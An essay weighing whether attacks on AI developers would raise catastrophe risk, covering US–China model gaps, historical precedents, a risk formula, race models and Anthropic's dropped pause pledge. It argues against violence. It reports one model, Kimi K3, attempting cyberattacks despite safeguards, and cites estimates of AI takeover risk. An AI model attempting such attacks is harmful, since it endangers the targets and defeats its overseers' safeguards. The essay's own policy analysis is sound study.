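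There are several estimates for 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models on a range of benchmarks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked only at hacking and related tasks. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports a study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) that compared China's leading open-weight models with closed frontier models. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, reported an overall estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The highest figure is a projection in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

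| Estimate | What it covers | Chinese models behind by |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, tests in April 2026 | General ability | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 (via NDTV) | Open-weight against closed models | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 (via ServerNews) | General ability | About 6.5 months |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | General ability | Up to 9 months |

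CAISI's figure may be somewhat high. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, and notes that the gap stayed roughly constant on Artificial Analysis's index while CAISI reported a widening one. But CAISI also ran private tests, in which DeepSeek's model did worse than its developer had claimed.

Other comparisons make the two countries look almost level. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7%. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3% in October. The analyst compared scores on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. These percentages are differences in score, and a small difference can take months to make up. Only three of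 LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shows how much comparisons between Chinese and American models depend on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models at front-end coding, or building the parts of websites that users see. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, and the most capable American models got to between 28 and 29.

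Chinese models have probably fallen further behind since the summer. In July Kimi K3 was three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's index. By late November, according to Tom's Hardware, the best Chinese model had 47 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65. Artificial Analysis changed its method in between, which explains some of the difference. But American officials had also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed new models as a result.

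### Whether one setback could close the gap

The American lead over China is the lead of the most advanced American company. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If an attack that month had stopped all work at OpenAI for a year, Anthropic's model would still have been just as far ahead of the Chinese ones. The gap would then have narrowed only if Anthropic and Google had made slower progress without OpenAI to compete with, or if China had sped up for reasons unrelated to the attack.

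For a Chinese developer to take the lead, an attack would have to hold back Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together for about half a year. Even that might not be enough, since Tom's Hardware also ranks Meta above the Chinese companies. No lone attacker or small group has done anything close to that much damage.

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three frontier companies with dozens of capable Chinese ones. If that is right, losing a single company would hurt the United States more than China. But the United States would still have two frontier companies, and a dozen companies that are six months behind are not equivalent to one at the frontier.

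Chinese developers also lack the computing power to take quick advantage of an American setback. According to Epoch AI, which traced the supply of AI chips through customs records, the United States received about 72% of the computing power added worldwide between 2022 and June 2026, and China less than 10% (summarised in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*). In the first half of 2026 the American share was 78%. Cottier (2026) estimates in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. If an attack forced OpenAI to give up chips, a Chinese buyer would need an American export licence to get them, but OpenAI's American rivals would not.

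The Institute for Progress estimates that America has 16 times as much computing power for training as China, yet is only six or seven months ahead in capability. It attributes the small lead largely to Chinese distillation of American models, though China has rejected American accusations of aggressive distillation. If the institute is right, a setback for the American leaders would slow Chinese developers too, and the gap would close even less.

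### A shorter lead and less time for caution

An attack could make China's progress matter more even if no Chinese developer took the lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow down AI development only by as much as they are ahead. On this view, American companies could use their lead to work on safety. If a setback to the leader delayed the American frontier by three weeks, a seven-month lead would shrink to a little over six months, and a future slowdown would have to be three weeks shorter.

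Three weeks is not much, but politicians may respond more to how secure the lead looks than to its length. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer. When a strong Chinese model appeared in June, the Trump administration was still debating how to release Anthropic's newest models safely, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). After Kimi K3 came out, NDTV reported, the White House adviser David Sacks argued against slowing America down with excessive regulation. This is speculation, but an attack that made a leading American company look fragile might strengthen that argument, even if the attack was far too small to let China overtake anyone.

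### Primate research in Tübingen and Shanghai

Research has sometimes moved somewhere with looser rules after a campaign against it. Nikos Logothetis, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, Germany, experimented on monkeys to study the brain. An activist took a job there as an animal keeper and filmed in secret, and German television broadcast the footage in September 2014. Protests followed, and Logothetis and his colleagues received insults and threats. In spring 2015 he announced that he would finish his current experiments on monkeys and then work on rodents.

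The dispute continued for years. In 2018 Logothetis faced criminal charges over delays in putting down sick animals, and the Max Planck Society restricted his work with animals until the case ended that December without a conviction. In January 2020 *Science* reported that he planned to move to Shanghai with members of his group, to run a new primate research centre with the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo. The centre was to have room for thousands of monkeys. Logothetis said that the Chinese authorities and public accepted such research much more readily than Europeans did.

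European law allows experiments on primates only for certain purposes and only if no other species would do. Before a project can start, an authority must weigh the harm to the animals against the likely benefit. China had national regulations on laboratory animals, and its research institutes had ethics committees, but its 2018 standard for reviewing animal welfare was a recommendation rather than a requirement. The legal limits in Shanghai were therefore weaker, although that doesn't prove the animals there fared worse.

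The case supports the claim that hostility can drive skilled people abroad. But Logothetis announced the move almost five years after he decided to stop experimenting on monkeys, and by then a prosecution had damaged his relations with his employer. Other German laboratories continued to experiment on monkeys. The campaign used publicity and legal action as well as threats, whereas an attack on an AI company would expose the attacker to prosecution.

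China also offered Logothetis better conditions for his work than Germany did. Most AI researchers in America would find worse conditions in China. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, according to research Qian cites. Salaries at Chinese companies are roughly an eighth of those at the leading American ones, and a shortage of computing power leaves researchers less free to experiment. Someone who left OpenAI out of fear would have better offers in America than in China.

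### The strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not started operating. Israel feared Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the strike increased the danger. On her account, Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb, but Saddam Hussein had not yet given the scientists a firm order to build one or the resources to do so. International inspectors and French technicians would also have made it hard to misuse the reactor.

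After the strike, Saddam released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and set up a secret weapons programme based on enriching uranium. Inspectors discovered how large it was only after the Gulf War of 1991. Braut-Hegghammer argues that by then Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

Defenders of the strike reply that Saddam wanted a bomb anyway, and that Israel took away his quickest route to one. Ten years later he still had none. In *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011), the historians Hal Brands and David Palkki give the first point some support, using captured Iraqi records to show that Saddam was already talking before 1981 about how a nuclear weapon would help him fight Israel. Braut-Hegghammer could still be right about what changed, because Saddam could have wanted a bomb without running a competent programme to build one. The two sides disagree about how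 fast Iraq would have moved if Israel had left the reactor alone, which nobody can observe. Both can accept that the work became more secret.

Osirak is a poor precedent for the lead passing to a rival, because no rival took over Iraq's position. The same government continued its nuclear programme in a more dangerous way. It could also order scientists to work in secret and fund them with oil money, whereas an AI company can't hide because it needs customers, investors and enormous data centres. The firebombing of Altman's home also did far less damage than the Israeli strike, burning a gate rather than destroying a programme's central facility. Osirak is more relevant to what a government might do if it came to see AI companies as too vulnerable to leave in private hands.

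### Whether a government programme would be more careful

A government that took over a developer's work could keep it in guarded facilities and vet the staff, which should make it harder for spies to steal a model and for criminals to misuse it. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the American government would and should take charge, in large part because of the risk of theft. A company can improve its security too, but it has to sell its models to the public and can't call on an intelligence service.

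A government would also have more authority to stop training. When OpenAI paused training in 2026, its rivals kept releasing models. A single national programme that replaced every domestic developer would have no domestic rivals and no investors expecting revenue. Some public bodies have managed dangerous technology very well under such conditions. The US Navy has operated nuclear reactors since the 1950s and says it has never had a reactor accident.

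However, officials who have the authority to stop may not use it. The United States began the Manhattan Project largely out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944 it was fairly clear that Germany was nowhere near one, but the project continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left because of this. Public bodies also have deadlines. In 1986 NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* after engineers at one of its contractors warned against it, and all seven crew members died.

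Military aims are another reason for doubt. A national defence programme would probably want models that are good at hacking, deception and planning operations, abilities that safety teams try to limit. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons is direct evidence about which restrictions a government might drop if it were in charge, though it is only one case under one administration.

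Secrecy would make mistakes harder to find. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's security that the company had missed, and they could tell the public about them. A secret programme might give outside experts clearance to do similar work, but they couldn't publish the results, and an employee who published them might go to prison. In December 1949 the government's nuclear plant at Hanford, in Washington state, deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air as part of a military experiment. People living nearby did not find out until 1986.

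Governments have competent AI safety testers. CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 within about a week of its release and reported that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. The influence of such testers on a military programme would depend largely on whether they could delay it or only advise it. A government would probably also need to hire the companies' engineers, who would bring their working habits, good or bad.

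A government programme would probably protect its models from theft better than a company does, but would be worse at letting outsiders check its work. The most important question for somebody who fears extinction is whether it would stop when tests went badly, and the historical record on that is mixed. Whether it would be more careful also depends on which company it replaced. A programme with strong independent testers could easily be more careful than xAI, but would find it harder to improve on Anthropic.

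## How large the differential harm could be

The four premises give the direction of the effect but not its size. To estimate the size, we need each developer's chance *p* of being the first to build a dangerously capable system, and the risk *r* of catastrophe if that developer is first. The total risk is the sum of *p* × *r* across all developers.

### The formula

Suppose a setback lowers one developer's chance of being first by *d* percentage points, and other developers gain those points. The total risk changes only because those points are now multiplied by the gainers' risks instead of the harmed developer's. The change is therefore *d* times the difference between the gainers' average risk, weighted by how many points each gained, and the harmed developer's risk.

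Premises 1 and 2 are about which developer loses the points, premise 3 is about how many points move and where they go, and premise 4 is about whether the difference is positive. The formula assumes that somebody will eventually build such a system, so the chances add up to 100%. It also assumes that the setback doesn't change each developer's own risk, an assumption that the race models discussed below give reason to doubt.

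### An invented example

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, have a 40%, 35% and 25% chance of being first, and the risk each poses if it is first is 10%, 15% and 30%. The total risk is 16.75%, of which A contributes 4 percentage points, B 5.25 and C 7.5. C contributes the most although it is the least likely to be first.

Suppose one developer loses ten points and the other two share them in proportion to their existing chances. The table shows the result for three cases.

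| Developer harmed | Risks of A, B and C | Total risk before | Average risk of the gainers | Change in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10%, 15%, 30% | 16.75% | 21.25% | Up 1.1 points |
| A | 90%, 92%, 95% | 91.95% | 93.25% | Up 0.3 points |
| B | 10%, 15%, 30% | 16.75% | 17.7% | Up 0.3 points |

In the first case, ten points move from a developer with a 10% risk to rivals whose risk averages just over 21%. The result depends heavily on how the rivals split those points. Total risk would rise by half a point if B took all ten, and by two points if C did. The half-point figure is probably the better guide, because the evidence on who gains from a setback suggests that the nearest rival would get most of the benefit, and the nearest rivals currently have similar safety grades.

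The second case is for someone who thinks all three developers would very probably cause a catastrophe. A is again the safest and C the most dangerous, but the developers that gain are only 3.25 points worse than A. The argument is weakest for people who think every developer is almost equally deadly, and they include many of the people it is meant to dissuade. They could reply that 0.3 points matters more when the chance of survival is only 8%, because it is a twenty-fifth of that chance. But 0.3 points represents the same number of lives whatever the starting level.

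In the third case, the attacker harms B, the middle developer. More than half of the points B loses go to A, which is safer than B, and this offsets most of the damage from the points that go to C. So an attack on a developer of average care does little differential harm, even when the developers differ greatly. OpenAI, the only frontier developer known to have been attacked, is above the industry average for care but close to the average of its two nearest rivals.

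### Trying realistic numbers

Ten points is a large loss. The firebombing of Altman's home had no visible effect on OpenAI's position, and two pauses in training during 2026 left the company in the top two. If the harmed developer lost one point instead of ten, the risk of catastrophe in the first case would rise by 0.11 points, or about one chance in 900. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, that rise amounts to an expected loss of about nine million lives. The same arithmetic makes every other small effect on the risk of extinction look large too, including any benefit from delay, so it can't show that this effect is the one that matters.

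Estimates of *r* vary widely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) collects several, including a 75% probability of catastrophe if development goes at full speed, a forecasting group's 25% probability of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100, and medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. These figures describe the world or a scenario, but the formula requires the difference between one developer and another.

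Greenblatt (2025) comes nearer to that in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, which estimates how the risk of an AI takeover varies with the effort put into preventing it. He puts the risk at 7% if governments cooperate closely and allow ten years for safety work, and at 75% if hardly anyone makes an effort. The 68-point gap is a generous upper limit on the difference between two companies, since no company could bring about the first scenario alone. Even at that limit, moving one point from the most careful developer to the least careful would raise the total risk by only 0.7 points.

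Someone who thinks the risk is very high or very low for every developer must also think that the differences between developers are small. If every developer's risk is above 90%, no two can differ by more than ten percentage points, and if every risk is below 5%, no two can differ by more than five. The argument is therefore strongest for someone who thinks the outcome is uncertain and depends a good deal on which developer builds advanced AI first.

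### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the people an attacker might kill or injure, the public's reaction, and what a government might do to AI companies and their critics afterwards. Each of these could easily matter more than a fraction of a percentage point. The formula also assumes that attacks don't change how cautious each developer is or when a dangerous system arrives.

The result therefore measures the strength of one argument against attacks, not whether an attack would be acceptable. If the developers that gained were safer than the one harmed, the formula would give a negative number, but this would not justify an attack, any more than a low number of expected casualties would justify arson.

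Formal models of technology races cover two of the omissions, caution and timing. Researchers use these models to work out what competitors would do if each pursued its own interests under stated rules. The models can show whether a plausible-sounding claim follows from its assumptions, but not how real companies behave.

### When the leader's advantage shrinks

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and otherwise there is a disaster for everyone. The model also includes *enmity*, which measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team doesn't care who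 succeeds, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader took more precautions than this, the second team would find it worthwhile to drop its own and win. When enmity is at its maximum of 1 and the lead is 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, so the risk of disaster is 40%. If a setback cuts the lead to 0.4, the risk rises to 60%. With enmity at one half, the same setback raises the risk from zero to 20%.

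This is a different kind of damage from the one the formula measures. The teams in the model have identical preferences, so which one leads makes no difference to safety, and there is no differential harm. The danger is that a smaller lead makes the leader less careful. In the invented example, if losing ten points also raised A's own risk from 10% to 12%, the total would rise by another 0.6 points, about half the original effect.

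The result depends on what the teams know. A team that knows only its own capability still takes fewer precautions after a setback, because it has less capability to spare. But if nobody knows even their own capability, every team chooses the same level of safety, and a setback doesn't change it. Real developers are somewhere in between, since they can test their rivals' public models but not their private ones. A large enough setback could also leave the former leader far behind, giving the new leader a comfortable lead and more room for caution.

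In the same model, having fewer teams usually reduces the danger, and Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams should merge and build trust. This does not seem to count against the argument, because a merger removes a competitor without destroying its safety work, and the attacks on record have not removed anybody from the race.

### Laggards and leaders

A smaller lead does not always make a race more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing over a risky military technology. Each learns more about the technology over time, with some randomness. At any point, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Extra power improves a state's odds of winning but raises the risk of a disaster, which would be worse for both states than losing. A state that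 reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely.

Whether the race becomes more dangerous as the laggard catches up depends on how hostile it is to the leader and how well its existing technology works. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile or not very capable laggard holds back from cutting corners until it draws level, so a shrinking lead makes the race more dangerous. A highly hostile and fairly capable laggard is willing to cut corners while it is behind, because that is its only good chance of winning. If it catches up, it can achieve the same performance with a version of the technology it understands better, and the shared risk falls.

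So whether a smaller lead raises or lowers the danger can depend on how the rivals see each other. American AI companies compete fiercely, but probably none of them sees a competitor's success as nearly as bad as a catastrophe. If so, a smaller lead among them would be dangerous. A smaller lead could reduce the danger between governments that regard each other as enemies. Stafford and colleagues warn against reading their results as advice to widen or narrow the gap between rivals, and think that reducing hostility may work better. They also assume that a player's position doesn't affect how fast it learns, so they leave out the possibility that a leader could use its better AI to extend its lead.

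The harm also depends on how much a small lead is worth. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models military technology races and finds that they are usually more dangerous when a small advantage in performance greatly increases the chance of victory. In such races, states that discover they are close together cut safety drastically, while those that discover they are far apart compete less.

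A newer model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), allows for more restraint. Two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. Both firms race when the danger is low and follow a pattern called *pacing* when it is high. At intermediate levels, either pattern is possible. Under pacing, the firm behind always races, while the leader may go a certain distance ahead of safety knowledge and then pause until either that knowledge or its rival catches up.

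A setback to the leader would let its rival catch up sooner, which could cut short a pause. However, firms that are level also pause together if they are not too far ahead of safety, so a smaller lead would not necessarily start a reckless race. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to pacing, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds. If companies became more secretive in response to violence, as some opponents of violence predict, pacing would be harder to sustain.

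Some evidence also comes from an experiment with human players. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved the player one step forward, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps but increased the risk of a setback at the end. Players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often, and those who were ahead less often. This suggests that a developer that loses ground may become less careful, whatever its rivals do.

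But the researchers had not planned this analysis, and the data supported neither of their preregistered hypotheses. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant in one version of their full analysis but not in another. The opponent's choice in the previous round predicted a player's choice more reliably, and unsafe choices tended to provoke unsafe replies. The players also risked only their own winnings, not a disaster that would harm everyone.

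### The value of delay

The invented example also leaves out the possibility that a setback would give the world more time. Gan's model helps show when extra time is valuable. In it, three identical companies each decide what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. The model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering of new models to when it surpasses human scientists in every field, and safety research continues throughout. In the main scenario, the companies race through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that slowed all three would extend the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

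At racing speed, slowing all three companies enough to add one month would lower the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points. This exceeds the 1.1 points of differential harm in the invented example, so a long enough delay could in principle outweigh the harm of having a worse leader. Gan calls his numbers illustrative, and they depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces danger.

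A month of delay is valuable in the model only because researchers use it to learn how to make AI safer. If they learned nothing, slower development would increase the risk, because dangerous systems would be around for longer before the period ended. An attack on one company would not produce this kind of delay, because it would interrupt the research too and would delay the industry far less than it delayed the victim.

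Gan also models a case in which one company restrains itself almost completely while the other two remain free. Its rivals reduce the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, only about 27% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. This figure overstates the benefit of an involuntary setback. In the model, the restrained company continues its safety research for years, its chips and staff never move to a competitor, and all three companies are equally careful. These assumptions exclude both displacement and differential harm.

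## Objections to relying on the argument

One reason to be wary of relying on the argument, even if every premise is true, is that it may prove too much. If an attack on a careful developer helps a careless one, so does anything else that slows the careful developer, such as a protest outside its offices, a law in its home country or its own decision to stop. Someone who wants AI development to stop might therefore dismiss the argument as the industry's excuse for carrying on.

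People use the same reasoning in all these cases. Scott Alexander used it in 2022 against shaming AI companies, and opponents of American regulation use it when they warn that China will win. The reasoning has had the most practical effect on voluntary pauses, because Anthropic relied on it when dropping a pledge.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic first made this commitment in September 2023 and withdrew it on 24 February 2026.

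Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem, in which a step would benefit everyone if all took it but harms anyone who takes it alone. It says that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers could no longer do useful safety research. This reasoning applies premises 3 and 4 of the argument about violence to a delay that the company chooses for itself. Anthropic added that the situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

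Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the change. Its tests could no longer show that its models were safe, but they didn't show that the models were dangerous either, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone, since the think tank RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Futurism.

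Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, gave his personal view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that meeting the old version's highest security requirements could have meant pausing for years. He thought some companies not far behind would see a lone pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He also had a complaint unrelated to rivals, which was that declaring a model had crossed a danger threshold could have forced a pause under the old policy, so he felt enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result.

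The old pledge was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that it had an escape clause. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but the next version let it do so if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards when it dropped the pledge. Anthropic (2026) made clear in April that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and that summer it paused some of its riskier training.

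Even so, Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so would have hurt its reputation more under the pledge. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi newsletter, worries in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company will no longer keep itself physically able to pause.

Anthropic's reasoning is more plausible for a pause lasting years than for one lasting days, such as OpenAI's in September 2026. Someone could accept that reasoning for long pauses and still doubt that an attack like the April firebombing would change which developer leads.

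### Rules that bind every developer

The best reply to the objection is that a rule for every developer slows them all, so none gains from another's restraint. Anthropic itself reaches this conclusion, saying that the best way to implement its recommendations for the industry is probably to have third parties decide whether each frontier developer has made an adequate case for safety, using similar standards across countries. Karnofsky writes that regulators may read the new policy as an admission that "we can't leave this up to the companies", which he agrees with. Williams and Freund reply that, by its own logic, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it has.

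Protesters can avoid the problem in the same way, by campaigning for a law that covers the whole industry. Shaming one company into stopping alone might help its rivals.

A national law still leaves out other countries. Alexander addresses this worry in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He starts from an estimate that America has ten times as much computing power as China, which he thinks is worth one or two years of progress. He then considers the main proposals, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which would require the largest companies to publish a safety policy, test their models for dangerous abilities, report alarming results to the government and protect whistleblowers.

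Alexander puts the cost of the testing at about $25 million, for a model that might cost $25 billion or more to train. That is a thousandth of the total at most, though people who work at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring it closer to 1%. He adds another 1% for what campaigners might ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that reveal their location. With these costs, America could train a model 9.8 times as large as China's best instead of ten times. By Alexander's own conversion of computing power into time, America would lose less than a week.

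Decisions about chip exports affect America's lead over China far more than safety rules do. Alexander cites projections from the Institute for Progress in which America adds 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggles chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continues at its usual rate. If the American government allowed sales of advanced chips to China, the advantage would fall to about two to one. Alexander isn't sure that safety rules would help China on balance, because rules that make data centres more secure would make it harder for Chinese spies to steal American models.

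These costs are rough guesses, and some of Alexander's readers thought them much too low. One objected that tracking chips would mean redesigning how companies sell them and run data centres. Another pointed out that some campaigners want to cap the computing power used in training, which would cost far more than 1%, a cost that would grow each year. In 2026 China was four to nine months behind, closer than Alexander assumed, although losing a week from a lead that long would hardly matter.

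His reply works for light rules like the ones he describes, but it doesn't show that America could unilaterally stop training new models without losing much. Alexander says that most people who want a pause want a mutual one, and that PauseAI is asking for a treaty that China would have to sign.

### Whether violence differs in kind from law

Attacks on AI developers are bound to do uneven damage, whatever the attacker intends, because an attacker can only strike a particular house or office. By contrast, a national law can cover every developer in a country, and an international agreement can cover every developer in the world.

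Eliezer Yudkowsky also argues that in a country that works well, the state's force is predictable. It comes from a short list of known sources, and people can learn the rules and avoid it. A company that obeyed an AI law would have no reason to fear that force and could expect its rivals to obey too, which would relieve some of the pressure to race. Attackers can't give a company these assurances. If it gave in to one attacker, its rivals would have made no commitment to do the same, and the next attacker might want something else.

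However, governments don't always apply their power evenly. For example, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic, the company with the best safety grade, a supply chain risk. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, no other AI company has faced an equivalent sanction, not even a Chinese one. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued more generally that states can use force capriciously too, such as by choosing whom to prosecute.

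If all that matters is who gains, a measure like the Pentagon's is open to the same criticism as an attack. The argument from differential harm applies to any measure, legal or violent, that falls on one or a few developers rather than all of them. It counts against violence because violence always falls on a few.

I think the objection therefore partly succeeds.

If the argument counts against violence, it also counts against laws that burden some developers more than others and against one company pausing alone. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because helping a rival is only one drawback, and benefits can outweigh it. A company that pauses can spend the time on safety work. Because it knows its own models, its willingness to lose money over them also gives outsiders some evidence about the danger. Karnofsky thinks that pausing alone to warn others might one day be a company's best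 option.

An attack has no comparable benefits. The attacker knows no more about the models than any other outsider, and the company loses time for safety work. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that violence could show how serious the situation is, much as a hunger strike does. Another thought people might just as easily conclude that the attacker and everyone who shares the attacker's fears are insane.

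### The silence about careless developers

An argument based on which developers would benefit from an attack gives no reason to spare the least careful one. If a setback there moved customers and staff to more careful companies, it would be an improvement by the argument's own standard. The argument therefore can't support a general rule against violence. Better evidence about the companies wouldn't fix this, because the problem comes from judging attacks by comparing companies.

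The argument's defenders can reply that they meant it only as an extra reason, for someone thinking about a well-known company with a safety team. That is fair, but the rule then needs other reasons to support it.

The most important objection is that the argument leaves out the wrong done to the victims. A guard, a sleeping child and a chief executive all have the same right not to be harmed, however the company is rated for safety. The security guard at Sam Altman's home, for example, had no say in how OpenAI tests its models.

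A rule against attacks that made an exception for careless developers would also leave each attacker to decide which developers were careless. Even experts who study the companies' documents find this hard to judge, and some critics consider every developer reckless.

People who fear AI would not be the only ones to claim an exception to the rule against violence. thezvi describes supporters of faster development who have called for violence against its opponents, reasoning that AI can cure disease, so anyone who delays it is a murderer. The AI critic Gary Marcus said in April 2026 that an investor had called for violence against him. Someone who claims the right to attack whoever seems most dangerous has no good objection when an opponent claims the same right.

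The redundancy argument also covers careless developers, but it shows only that an attack would be useless. The damage to lawful cooperation suggests that an attack would also do harm. An agreement to limit AI would need to include the careless developers above all, and their governments would have to enforce it. An attack on a careless company would give its leaders and its government a reason to refuse to deal with anyone who shared the attacker's fears. Yudkowsky compares the situation with the years after 1945, when people who feared nuclear war built a coalition for controls on the spread of nuclear weapons instead of attacking the owners of uranium mines. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on many of those controls despite hating each other.

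The effect on public support is less certain. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay summarised laboratory experiments in which people read news reports about protests. Reports of peaceful protest raised support for the protesters' cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while reports of violent protest had no clear effect. Another commenter doubted that such experiments capture everything violence does, such as frightening people into silence. If the results hold outside the laboratory, violent campaigns mostly miss out on support that peaceful ones could have won.

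### Whether the argument flatters the companies

The argument that an attack on Anthropic or OpenAI would make the world more dangerous depends on the belief that the world is safer with those companies near the front of AI development. That belief is convenient for the companies, and nearly every developer can point to a rival it considers worse. Alexander complains that industry leaders talk up the race with China when it helps them avoid regulation, then sell China their best technology when that is profitable.

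In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, says of the AI companies, "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place." He thinks they spent years holding up any broad regulation, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. If he is right, the companies helped create the situation in which one company's restraint benefits a worse one, and they now cite that situation as a reason not to restrain themselves.

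However, who is to blame for the race is a separate question from who would gain if one company fell behind. Tegmark's own institute ranks Anthropic and OpenAI highest on safety, so the comparison between developers doesn't depend on the companies' opinions of themselves. Someone can believe that OpenAI is less dangerous than xAI and still want the law to stop both.

A harder problem is that the careful companies might not use a lead to be cautious. In its revised policy, quoted by Axios, Anthropic promises to delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In August 2026 it was about three weeks ahead of OpenAI, which few people would call significant. The promise probably had little force then, so Anthropic's lead produced less caution than its safety grade suggests. AI Safety Newsletter says that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind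 has a robust commitment against releasing models that it judges highly dangerous.

The same clause gives the argument some support. If Anthropic had a longer lead, it would be committed to waiting, and a setback that shortened the lead would release it from that commitment. But this matters only if a careful company first gets well ahead, and no company has done that since GPT-4.

The argument's praise for safety-conscious developers also makes it less persuasive to the people it is meant for. Someone tempted to attack an AI company presumably distrusts what such companies say about themselves, and may take any praise of OpenAI's safety work as publicity. The redundancy argument avoids this problem because it doesn't require praising any developer.

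### Practical reasons and conditional permission

Arguing that an attack wouldn't work can sound like advice to wait for one that would. Critics of the AI safety movement made this objection after the April 2026 firebombing. As thezvi describes their reasoning, anyone who rejects violence as ineffective without also calling it immoral must be willing to use it whenever they think it would succeed. Some critics also objected to writers who had called violence both ineffective and immoral, because those writers hadn't added that they would still condemn it if it worked.

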